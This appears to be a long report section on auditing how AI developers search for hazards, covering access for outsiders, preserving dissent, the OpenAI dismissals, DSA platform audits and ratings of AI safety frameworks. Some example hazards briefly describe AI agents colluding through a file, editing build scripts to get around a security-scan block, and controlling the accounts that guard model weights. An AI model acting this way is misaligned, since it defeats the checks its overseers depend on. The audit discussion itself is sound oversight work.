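An outsider who has never seen the system can contribute little more than general worries. Suppose the academic wrote "agents might collude" and the panel rejected it as too vague. With an afternoon's access to the agents' logs, the academic might have named the file the agents could use to collude.

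Developers have real reasons for secrecy, because model weights can be stolen and plans can leak to competitors. Ziosi and colleagues report that testing only a model's outputs is not enough for a rigorous safety assessment, but that deeper access raises security concerns. They list giving outsiders meaningful access without these dangers as an open problem. Outsiders may also have secrets, such as a tester's methods or a pharmacy's records, so the protection has to cover both sides.

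The available remedies differ in what they let an outsider see:

| Remedy | What the outsider can examine | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Plans, diagrams and past incidents | Could stop the outsider from warning anyone, unless it exempts reports to regulators |
| Supervised visit | The agents at work and their logs | A member of staff is watching |
| Replica with invented data | The same tools and permissions, perhaps with an older model | May not behave like the real system |
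| Secure enclave, a protected computing environment | The model's internals, without being able to copy them | Slow to set up and needs specialist skills |
| Named engineer who answers questions in writing | Whatever the outsider thinks to ask about | Depends on candid answers |

For most workshops, a confidentiality agreement, a replica and an engineer who answers within a day would probably be enough. A pharmacist needs to see the confirmation screen but has little use for a model's internals.

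The auditor should compare what each outsider asked to see with what they received, and note the dates of both. If an academic asked for logs on 3 May and got them on 2 June, after the panel had met, the developer limited what the academic could contribute. Where the developer couldn't safely give access, the audit should say that the outsiders only commented on a summary of the plan, and shouldn't count their attendance as outside scrutiny of the system.

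## Checking that people could disagree, and that disagreement was kept

A participant with full access to the system may still not say what worries them, perhaps because the head of infrastructure has just praised the design. If someone does object, the company may lose the objection afterwards. The minutes may omit it, an average may hide it (as the median hid the 40% estimate of the risk to the model's weights), or a committee may soften it until everybody can sign.

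These failures need different remedies. More detailed minutes can't recover what nobody said, and having people write down their views privately before a meeting doesn't help if the secretary records only the conclusion.

### What a record without objections can mean

In the invented example, the panel rejected 12 candidates on 28 May. One of them read: "The ordering dashboard ranks pharmacies by speed, so pharmacists confirm orders without reading them and patients get the wrong drugs." The panel's reason was that pharmacies set their own targets. The developer sent all 14 participants the list of rejections and invited them to a call on 4 June. The minutes of the call read "No objections."

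In September the auditor asks each participant privately whether any rejected hazard belonged in the register. Four of the 14 name the dashboard.

This shows that the minutes were misleading. "No objections" could have meant that everyone agreed, that most people hadn't read the list, that some were afraid to speak, or that somebody objected and the secretary didn't write it down. The panel may still have been right, since the other ten may have had good reasons to agree with it.

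A long run of unanimous verdicts is more informative than a single one. The panel's minutes record all 22 of its verdicts as unanimous. If each of the three members had an independent 5% chance of privately disagreeing with each verdict, the chance that nobody disagreed with any of the 22 would be 0.95^66, or about 3%. Real disagreements tend to cluster on a few difficult candidates, so the true chance is higher, but the auditor should still ask the members what they thought.

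### Why an appointed critic is a poor substitute

Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate to prevent silence. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether this works as well as authentic dissent, meaning disagreement from someone who holds the dissenting view and hasn't been asked to argue it.

Nemeth describes two of the experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. They all favoured a low sum, and the messages they saw were scripted. In some groups, a dissenter argued for a high sum out of apparent conviction. In others, the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate. The rest had no dissenter. Both kinds of dissenter used identical arguments.

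Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced authentic dissent produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending what they already believed.

The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) measured how many solutions people proposed to a management problem and how good the solutions were. It compared authentic dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to believe it. Authentic dissent beat all three, so even a sincere believer had less effect when the experimenter had assigned the role. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with somebody who is acting, because they can't change an actor's mind.

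Neither experiment measured whether a group reached the right decision, and people who type to scripted colleagues have no careers at stake. The results also seem to conflict with an earlier review. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 summary of the research found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't. But Schwenk compared having a devil's advocate with having none, whereas Nemeth mainly compared a devil's advocate with a real dissenter. An appointed critic could easily be better than no critic and worse than a real dissenter. Nemeth's finding that a devil's advocate can entrench people's views is harder to reconcile with Schwenk's, and it would make the technique risky in a group that has almost made up its mind.

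*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) supports Nemeth's ranking. The participants were 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups everyone initially favoured the same option, and in others one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Groups tended to seek information that supported their favoured option, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

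*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) provides the best evidence that dissent improves the decision itself. In the experiment, 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates, using a hidden profile like the one Stasser and Titus had used. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong favourite hardly ever chose the right candidate. Groups that started out divided did significantly better, even when every member's favourite was wrong, and better still when one member already preferred the right candidate. A single dissenter helped about as much as three people with three different opinions. Divided groups did better mainly because they discussed the case more intensively.

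A mistaken objection can still be useful because it makes the others look at the facts again, which is a good reason to welcome an objection to a panel's verdict before anyone knows whether it is right. Not all hidden-profile experiments have found that disagreement helps, though. When Stasser and Titus tried a version of their 1985 experiment in which groups started out divided, 12% of those groups found the best candidate, against 24% of the groups that started in agreement.

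Disagreement can also do harm. De Dreu and Weingart report that the benefit "breaks down quickly when conflict becomes more intense". *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, a meta-analysis of 78 articles, found that disagreement among top managers over fundamental questions of strategy damages their relationships and disrupts their decision-making. Executives have to work with that disagreement for years, whereas a panel can settle a dispute about a dashboard in an afternoon. The finding is therefore a weak argument against dissent in a hazard search, but a fairly strong one against letting the same dispute continue from session to session.

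A developer would do best to invite somebody who already doubts the plan. If everyone seems to like it, a written case against it is probably the best alternative. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment firm that, after deciding to buy a stock, has somebody spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong and then defend the memo under questioning. She thinks this comes close to authentic dissent because the writer has to think the case through.

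A pre-mortem falls between the two, since assuming failure is a kind of role but people give their own reasons for it. None of these experiments included a pre-mortem.

### How much the evidence on groupthink supports

The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term "groupthink" for a close group's tendency to value agreement so highly that its members stop testing their decisions. The idea is plausible, and auditors will be tempted to apply the term to any quiet meeting.

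The evidence for groupthink is weaker than its fame suggests. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) point out that research on it has mostly relied on ratings made after the decision. People who know that a decision went badly may remember less disagreement than there was, because they believe that bad decisions come from too little debate. Such studies can't establish cause and effect. Experiments that deliberately create disagreement avoid this problem, but they test the effects of dissent rather than Janis's full account of why groups suppress it.

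An audit report should describe what happened without diagnosing why. For example, it can state that four participants disagreed with a rejection and that the minutes record no objection, because the company can check both facts. It should not state that the panel suffered from groupthink, which is a theory about the members' motives.

### Formal channels for dissent

A formal channel gives an objection somewhere to go after a meeting has ignored it. Two American agencies have well-known ones.

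At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with an established agency position on a technical matter can file a differing professional opinion in writing. A panel of people who weren't involved in the decision reviews it, including one from a list the employee suggests. A senior manager then gives a written decision, which the employee can appeal. Staff who object to a document before the agency has issued it can use a separate process.

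NASA introduced its formal dissent process after losing the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During that flight, engineers wanted images of the wing that foam had hit, but managers didn't obtain them. One engineer wrote an email calling this the wrong answer but never sent it to the managers. Under the later process, someone who disagrees with a decision can either support it anyway or ask for a higher-level review. In a review, the two sides jointly set out the facts and their positions and take them to the next level of management. If necessary, they can continue up to the head of the agency.

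An AI developer could copy several of these features. Letting the objector suggest a reviewer makes it harder for a manager to choose three friends as reviewers. A joint statement of the facts stops the manager from summarising the objection badly. NASA's middle option, disagreeing but supporting the decision, would be useful in a hazard panel's minutes because most disagreements aren't serious enough to escalate.

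None of this shows whether staff trust the channel. The number of filings is hard to interpret on its own. If a developer with 2,000 employees receives three formal dissents in a year, managers may be settling most disagreements informally, or staff may think that filing a dissent would end their careers. An evaluation needs at least three more numbers: how many people had an objection serious enough to file, how many of them stayed silent, and how many of those who filed believe they suffered for it. Asking only the people who filed would make the channel look safer than it is, because it leaves out those who were too afraid to file.

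The outcomes of dissents are also ambiguous. If the company rejects every dissent, the reviews may be a formality, and if it accepts every one, people may be filing only when they are sure they will win.

### What the EU Code asks for

Measure 8.3 of the Safety and Security Chapter requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture", and the European Commission's text gives seven examples of what indicates one. In a company with such a culture, leaders set the tone, staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk, and incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking. Anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns and know the channels for doing so. People actively use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports. The company also tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate.

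Of these examples, the survey and the use of the channels are particularly useful to an auditor because they concern what staff do and expect rather than what a policy promises. But the examples are joined by "and/or", so a signatory could try to meet the measure without running a survey.

The indicator on retaliation is also narrow. It lists dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad evaluations and a hostile working environment, but it is about people who give the authorities information on systemic risks and have reasonable grounds to believe it is true. It doesn't clearly cover an engineer who argues with a panel or talks to an outside evaluator.

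Public frameworks add little evidence about whether staff can disagree. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve published frameworks a median score of 20% for risk governance, but they warn that documented commitments may not reflect what a company does. Staff could be free to disagree at a developer with a poor framework, or afraid to at one with a good framework.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, as the Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October 2026. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

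A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They deny leaking to the press and say they don't believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that internal policies "were being developed in real time".

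Each also described the reason the company had given. Korbak says he was told, only in conversation, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Wang says the reason was her access to an executive's email, which she had been given for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni says the company told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing its intellectual property.

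The letter is mainly about the effect on those who stayed. The three worry that the dismissals, and what people inside and outside the company have said about them, have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They argue that if conduct that was normal a month earlier can now end in sudden dismissal, everyone has to guess what is allowed.

OpenAI disputes this. It says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In a memo the company shared, a research leader told staff, "We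 do not terminate employees for raising concerns", and strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. The company has not published the details of the violations.

An auditor can see the problem for a hazard search without deciding who is right. An employee deciding whether to object next week probably doesn't know who is right either, and will act on what they expect to happen. The letter and the memo are both poor evidence of that expectation, since the letter is from people who have just lost their jobs and the memo is from management. However well designed a channel is on paper, the auditor has to ask staff what they think would happen if they used it.

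### Five tests

**Auditors can compare private notes with the minutes.** The pre-mortem sheets already show what people thought before they heard anyone else. Each panel member can also write "accept" or "reject" on a card, with one line of reasons, before the panel discusses each candidate. If the cards are split two to one but the minutes record a unanimous decision, a good argument may well have changed someone's mind, and the auditor should check that the minutes include it.

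**Survey people anonymously.** The survey should ask about particular events as well as feelings. "Did you hold back an objection in the May sessions?" is harder to answer with a slogan than "Do you feel comfortable speaking up?" It should also ask what would happen to someone who objected to a launch. In the example, the auditor asks the four people who disagreed about the dashboard whether they had said so on the call:

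| Answer | What happened to the objection | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes. The chair said the panel had already considered it." | Voiced, then lost | A recording, or other people's notes of the call |
| "No. The head of product was listening." | Never voiced | Who else stays quiet when that person attends |
| "No. I'd like to be invited back." | Never voiced | How the company chooses its outside participants |
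| "No. I only changed my mind in August, when our branch got the ranking." | Did not exist yet | Whether anyone can reopen a rejection |

A single figure of four out of 14 would have concealed these differences. Better minutes would have preserved only the first objection.

Auditors should interview former employees and outsiders whom the company never invited back, because they have less to fear from its managers. Some may believe that a confidentiality agreement forbids them to talk, so the company should confirm in writing that they may speak to the auditor. Because they may also have grievances, the auditor should treat what they say as a lead and look for documents or a second witness to confirm it.

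The auditor could trace five objections from the past year to their outcome, including one from a junior person and one that would have delayed a launch. For each, the file should show who received it, when they replied, what reason they gave and what happened to the hazard. An overruled objection isn't evidence of a bad process if the reply addresses the argument. The auditor then finds out what happened to the people who objected. If three of the five got a worse appraisal the next time or stopped being invited to meetings, their colleagues will have noticed, even if there is an innocent explanation.

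Auditors can compare the draft and final versions of an entry to see whether disagreement was removed. Suppose the first draft of the entry on skipped security scans said, "The security consultant thinks the block won't work, because agents can still edit the scripts that the build instructions call." An engineer could have tested that claim in ten minutes. The final version says, "The effectiveness of the block will be kept under review," which everyone could agree to because it takes no position on whether the block works. The final entry should keep the consultant's objection, the answer to it, and whether the consultant accepted the answer.

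### How these tests can mislead

People can answer surveys strategically. Staff who own shares or like their colleagues may report an open culture to protect the company. Others may report fear because they lost an argument and want an ally. Questions about events help somewhat, because the auditor can compare the answers with dated notes. But when someone who wrote nothing down at the time says they kept quiet, nobody can check the claim.

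Small groups can't be properly anonymous. The fourth answer in the table mentions "our branch", which points to the only one of the 14 participants who works in a pharmacy. The auditor would have to rewrite that answer before showing it to anyone at the developer. Even a total can reveal individual answers, because if all five outsiders say they held back, a manager who sees the total knows what each of them answered.

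Survey researchers have a way to give people deniability. Everyone tosses a coin in private and answers "yes" if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. A "yes" then reveals little about the person who gave it, and the analyst can still estimate the number of true objectors:

*objectors* = 2 × (number of "yes" answers) − (number of people)

If four of 14 people object, the method produces nine "yes" answers on average, which gives the correct estimate of four. But if nobody objected, the coins alone would produce nine or more "yes" answers about 21% of the time. The method would work for a survey of 1,000 employees. In a single workshop, the randomness that protects people also makes the result nearly useless, so a conversation with an auditor they trust is probably better.

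A company that knows auditors look for disagreement can easily stage it, for instance by noting in each set of minutes that one participant "challenged the assumptions" before everyone agreed. Signs of staging are that the same person objects every time, that the objections concern wording or timing but never whether to launch, and that the group resolves each one before the meeting ends. An appointed devil's advocate can produce the same pattern without any intent to deceive, so the minutes should record when someone was playing that role. The auditor can ask the objector what they wanted the company to do differently, and whether they still want it.

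## What audits of risk identification have found so far

Few outsiders have examined how AI developers look for hazards. There is much more evidence about social networks, online shops and search engines. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), companies whose services of these kinds have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year what risks those services pose to society. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit, which covers this duty among many others, and publish both reports.

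### What the auditors must check

Article 34 of the DSA requires each platform to look for "systemic" risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service. The risks fall into four groups:

- illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, children or people's wellbeing

For most of these risks, the law covers "actual or foreseeable" effects, so a platform can't leave one out just because nobody has been hurt yet. It must also assess the risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them.

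The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/436 sets out how to audit all this. Under its Article 13, the auditor has to analyse:

- how the platform identified its risks, including those specific to a country or language, and whether it identified them "appropriately"
- how it judged the probability and severity of each risk
- what sources it used, how it collected the information, and whether it relied on scientific and technical insights
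- whether and how it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected
- how it decided which new features needed an assessment before launch
- whether it kept the supporting documents for at least three years

Article 13's questions about sources and affected groups help to show whether a search could have found anything new. The auditor must also evaluate how the platform's management took part in decisions about risk, which is a step towards finding out whether the search changed anything. But Article 13 doesn't mention risks that the platform considered and rejected, so an auditor could follow it closely without tracing any of them.

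Formally, auditors have broad access. The platform must open its data, staff, premises and computer systems to the auditor and let the auditor choose samples without interference. If the auditor has reasonable doubts about what the platform has presented, the auditor must adapt its methods to get the evidence it needs.

For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

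The word "appropriately" is the weak point because the regulation sets no benchmark for it. Holznagel points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that most of the detail in Article 13 concerns how the platform carried out its assessment. Auditors could conclude from this that they aren't expected to judge whether the platform found the right risks. Holznagel thinks that would be a mistake, since the DSA itself requires auditors to assess whether the platform complied with the law, not just the steps it took to try to comply.

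### The first 19 audits

The first audit reports appeared in late 2024 and covered 19 services. According to *From regulation to reality* (van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank, 2024), 18 received a negative overall opinion. The exception was Wikipedia (Gjorgjiev, 2026). But a platform can receive a negative overall opinion because of one badly worded notice to users.

The auditors were much less critical on risk. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reviews the conclusions of all 19 reports on Article 34 and on Article 35, which requires platforms to reduce the risks they find. Most conclusions were positive or positive with comments. Only X, formerly Twitter, received any negative ones. The auditors declined to give an opinion on some of these duties for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

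Albert found that the auditors mostly did procedural checks. They confirmed that a platform had a documented process, had linked its risks to countermeasures, and had paperwork that broadly matched the law's formal requirements. In its audit of YouTube, for example, the accounting firm EY inspected the criteria, thresholds and reasons behind each risk's score. Holznagel could not tell from the report whether EY had questioned those criteria or formed its own view of YouTube's risks. An auditor who worked this way at an AI developer would confirm that every risk in the register had a severity rating without checking whether any risks were missing.

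The auditors were just as cautious about assessments before a launch. Three different audit firms recommended that AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search set clearer internal rules on when a new feature needs an assessment. As Albert notes, none of the firms said that any particular feature should have had one. To say so, they would have had to decide what counts as a "critical impact", which the law doesn't define.

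The lack of benchmarks partly excuses the auditors, since an accounting firm has no agreed way to show that a video site overlooked a danger to elections. But according to Holznagel, EY's contract with Meta also ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, and the report left it to Meta to define ambiguous terms. For example, the law requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year, followed by a 24-hour block. Holznagel calls this surprisingly lenient, and found no case in which EY told Meta that its reading of the law was inadequate.

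Auditors who interpret the law themselves will sometimes contradict one another. Holznagel sees this as an advantage, because a vague duty becomes clearer when several parties have to say what they think it means. This is probably true for AI hazards too. If two auditors disagreed in public about whether a developer's search was adequate, the next developer would learn more about what an adequate search requires than if both had found the paperwork in order.

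Three of the firms also stated that they gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the platforms' algorithms. This left a large gap even for a video site, where algorithms choose what people watch. A similar exclusion at an AI developer would leave out most of what the company makes.

### Why four services received no opinion

The four services that received no opinion were all under investigation by the European Commission for possible breaches of these duties. The auditors argued that the Commission might hold evidence they hadn't seen, so they couldn't reach a conclusion. The European Contact Group, an industry group, had recommended this approach in many such cases. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, which carried out 17 of the 19 audits, all belong to it.

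Albert suspects that the auditors also worried about liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel finds no basis for the practice in the DSA. He notes that the auditors couldn't blame the platforms for withholding information, since EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully.

The auditors' argument seems weak, because someone else may always know more, and reasonable assurance has never required an auditor to see all the evidence. The practice also means that auditors stop examining the duties that a regulator has found suspicious. If it spread to AI, a developer could lose an independent check on its risk assessment as soon as an investigation opened.

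### What FTI asked X for

X was also under investigation, but its auditor, FTI Consulting, still gave its conclusions in X's *Independent Audit*, which covers the year to 23 August 2024.

| Duty under Article 34 | Conclusion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Identify, analyse and assess systemic risks | Positive with comments | X supplied its full risk assessment of September 2023, and FTI interviewed people who had worked on it; X had missed the deadline |
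| Consider how the platform's own systems and policies affect those risks | Negative | The assessment didn't make clear that X had considered its recommender systems, moderation or advertising for each risk |
| Keep the supporting documents for three years | No conclusion | FTI asked for the documents several times and never received them |

The negative conclusion contains the best example in these audits of an auditor finding a risk that the company had overlooked. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X's assessment treated the policy purely as a safeguard. FTI objected that leaving the posts up is a risk and only limiting their reach is a safeguard, so X should have assessed both. Noticing this did not require secret data. An auditor of an AI developer could likewise ask what harm each safeguard in the register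 might cause.

FTI also checked whether the reasoning in the assessment was logical. For the sale of illegal products and services, X had listed five ways harm could happen and five controls. None of the controls related directly to a particular risk, and X gave no estimate of how much they would help. X then halved the risk rating. FTI found little or no logical connection between risks, controls and remaining risk in many of X's other assessments too.

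On the third duty, FTI couldn't verify that X had kept its supporting documents, or that it had "originally generated and indexed" them. X said it had assessed its data practices in a separate document, which FTI never saw. FTI adds that evidence was harder to collect in some areas because X considered information commercially or legally privileged.

The missing documents make the first conclusion less convincing. FTI judged X's approach to identifying risks logical, but it had only the finished assessment and explanations from people who helped produce it. Drafts, meeting notes and discarded ideas would have shown whether X had looked for anything beyond the categories in the law. Similarly, when the Australian government launched its home insulation programme, readers of the finished risk register could not have seen that concern about safety had faded as the project plan was redrafted.

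FTI's report has defects of its own. Its summary states that X "does not preserve" the documents, which is a stronger claim than the detailed finding supports. FTI asked for the documents and received none, so X might have kept them and refused to hand them over. Where the report should discuss X's terms and conditions, it mostly repeats the paragraph on content moderation. Auditors who look for copied text in other people's records should also check their own reports for it.

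FTI found little sign that the assessment had influenced any decisions. It saw insufficient evidence that X's management had taken an active part in risk decisions, and noted that the new compliance team had struggled to assert its authority. X measured whether its safeguards worked only by the amount of prohibited content that its systems missed and users reported. That measure can't detect harms that users don't recognise or can't report.

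### How X responded

According to Albert, X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk. It cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law requires, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired a different auditor, BDO, which belongs to the same industry group as EY, Deloitte and KPMG.

BDO's audit report on X, *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. BDO reached no conclusion on ten duties because the European Commission was investigating X's compliance with them. These duties include identifying risks, considering how X's own systems affect those risks, and reducing them. BDO's overall opinion was negative only because of the missing conclusions, and would otherwise have been "positive with comments".

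BDO reached a positive conclusion on document retention, but the published evidence for it is thin. BDO asked somebody at X, learned that the company would keep the supporting documents for at least three years, and then inspected an item whose name is redacted in the public version. From this it "ascertained that the risk assessment was preserved at least three (3) years". X completed its first assessment in September 2023, less than two years before BDO's audit period ended, so X could not yet have kept it for three years. BDO may have meant that X had a suitable retention policy. Even then, its statement refers to the assessment itself, whereas FTI had asked for the supporting documents.

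X's motive for changing auditors isn't known. Companies may have good reasons to change, and some EU audit rules require it periodically. But Albert found that only two of the 19 services, X and AliExpress, had changed auditors by the second round, and X could have predicted that BDO would withhold its opinion on the disputed duties. As a result of the change, nobody followed up FTI's negative findings on risk in the next audit.

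BDO also warns that the process of finding systemic risks "may not account for new or unprecedented events", because it depends on known risks and expert judgement. This is true, and admitting it is better than promising completeness. However, every auditor could easily add the same sentence and then ignore the subject, and BDO's report describes no check of whether X had looked for new risks. BDO also consulted no outside parties, although the template for these reports has a section for their views.

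The second round as a whole gives little sign that the audits improved the search for risks. In KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports*, which covers 23 services, duties on content moderation drew the most negative opinions. Two civil society groups compared the platforms' first and second published sets of risk assessments and, according to Arning, found "no meaningful evolution" in how the platforms described and dealt with threats to public debate and elections. The comparison covers only one of the four groups of risks, so platforms may have improved on the others.

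In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties. It had not yet decided whether X had met its duties to assess and reduce risks.

### The European Board's own list

The European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, publishes a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent risks across all the large platforms. Auditors must also take this report into account where it is available. In *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, Watolla (2026) argues mainly that the Board's first report summarises what others have published without examining it. Watolla also objects that it covers only risks that have already occurred and ignores foreseeable ones. If Watolla is right, the report would be of little use for finding unprecedented hazards.

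The objection about materialised risks appears to rest on a misreading. Watolla quotes the Board's statement that its report "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised". The wording is awkward, but it means that the report leaves out past harms. The second report, from the European Board for Digital Services (2026), contains the same sentence, directly after a passage distinguishing a risk of harm from harm that has occurred.

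The European Board for Digital Services' report tends to miss new risks for two other reasons. It covers "prominent and recurrent" risks, which leaves out anything that only one person has noticed. It also includes some risks that platforms failed to report, but only if several independent experts have corroborated them. This rule is a sensible way to keep out rumours, but it would also have excluded the risk that only one expert noticed in the earlier example, that agents could control both of the accounts guarding a model's weights.

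Watolla is more persuasive on how platforms keep to the categories the law gives them. Meta added a category for deceptive and misleading behaviour, such as fraud, while the other social media companies mostly divided the law's four groups into smaller ones. Fraud isn't an unprecedented hazard either, but Meta's addition shows that the law allows companies to add categories.

### What AI developers have promised

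No comparable law requires AI developers to publish yearly audits of how they find risks. The fullest comparison of developers comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates their risk management. In it, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored each criterion, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

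Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On identifying unknown risks, every company scored between 0% and 10%. A score of 0% means the framework never mentions the subject, and 10% means it barely acknowledges it. Amazon and G42 suggested that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". No company described a process meant to discover risks it hadn't already listed.

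Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. It would score 54% overall and 47% for identifying risks, but at most 10% for unknown risks, because no company had a better practice to copy. A developer that wants to improve on unknown risks will have to borrow from other fields.

Most companies didn't explain in their frameworks why they had left out some kinds of risk. Cohere did. It rejected radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of models copying themselves, partly because studies of them were "limited in their methodological maturity". This is a bad reason to exclude unprecedented hazards, because research on a hazard that has never occurred will nearly always be immature. A company that followed this rule would start to worry about a new danger only after other people had studied it thoroughly.

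These scores measure what developers promise in their frameworks, not what they do. A developer that holds excellent pre-mortems but never mentions them in its framework would score 0%. For example, Anthropic described its open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for this work because it was described outside the framework and they couldn't tell whether the company still did it. Conversely, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report.

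The scores also involve judgement, and SaferAI had helped write one of the frameworks it scored, G42's, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism. The conflict of interest probably makes little difference to the result on unknown risks, where G42 did as badly as everyone else.

### Frameworks since the scoring

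Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy. The company published a separate compliance framework that December and a new version of its main policy in February 2026, after the assessment period closed. Stelling and colleagues note that their scores don't reflect the new version, so Anthropic's score is not an assessment of its current policy.

One way to judge a later policy is to check whether the company's list of dangers has changed. Anthropic kept the same eight pathways to catastrophe even after its models' break-ins, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has four fixed kinds of harm. Neither list is public evidence that the company has a process for finding new hazards, though an honest search can also leave a list unchanged, so such a process may still exist.

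The EU's AI Office may know more, because companies that have signed the EU Code must tell it how they identified risks. If the Office published even a short summary of the methods, outsiders could begin to compare what the companies do with what they promised.

### Outside reviews of AI developers

The nearest published equivalent to a DSA audit is METR's 2026 review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's risk report. METR's reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, whereas a DSA auditor has the right to question staff, visit offices and test systems. A platform can still fail to hand over documents, as FTI found, but FTI could at least record publicly that it had asked for them.

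Such a review can test the company's argument, much as FTI tested X's ratings, but it can't show how the company arrived at its list of dangers. No published review from 2025 or 2026 appears to have traced ideas from the notes of a developer's hazard session to the register.

OpenAI also asked METR to examine the break-in at Hugging Face. Such an investigation starts from an event that has already happened, but it could still reveal a good deal about the earlier search if the investigators asked whether anyone at the company had predicted such an event and what happened to the prediction.

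### Access, standards and money

The table compares the DSA audits with the two kinds of outside scrutiny that AI developers have received.

| | DSA audits | SaferAI's scoring | METR's review of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewers could see | Data, staff, premises and systems, by law | Published frameworks | One internal report |
| Standard | The DSA, often as the platform interprets it | 65 criteria based on other industries | Anthropic's own argument |
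| Who chose the reviewer | The platform | SaferAI | Needed Anthropic's cooperation |
| Could the company block publication? | No, but it may redact confidential parts | No | Yes, though it didn't |
| Could the company replace the reviewer? | Yes | No | Yes, by inviting someone else next time |

SaferAI was the most independent of the three and had the least access. The DSA auditors had by far the most access, but they depended on the companies they audited for their fees and their next contract. This tradeoff between independence and access is probably hard to avoid as long as companies control their own records, because a reviewer can be wholly independent only by relying on public documents.

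The DSA limits auditors' dependence on the companies they audit. The fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't sell the company other services related to the audit for a year before or after it. A firm can't audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years.

None of the DSA's protections stops a platform from dropping an auditor after an unwelcome report. Appointing auditors for a fixed term of perhaps four years, with the regulator approving any early dismissal, would be better than forbidding changes altogether. A ban could leave a company stuck with an incompetent auditor, or the public with one that had grown too friendly with the company. A regulator could also assign auditors itself, but it would then need staff who can tell a good auditor from a bad one.

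A cheaper reform would require every new auditor to list its predecessor's negative findings and state what had become of each. Under the European Commission's regulation, an auditor must take earlier audits into account when it plans its work, but doesn't have to answer each of their findings. On children's safety at X, for example, FTI gave a negative conclusion because X mostly took users' word for their age. A year later, BDO gave a positive conclusion on the same duty. X may have made real improvements in between, but the tests described in BDO's published report don't address FTI's objection. If BDO had been required to respond to it, readers could tell whether the conclusion changed because X had improved or only because the auditor was different.
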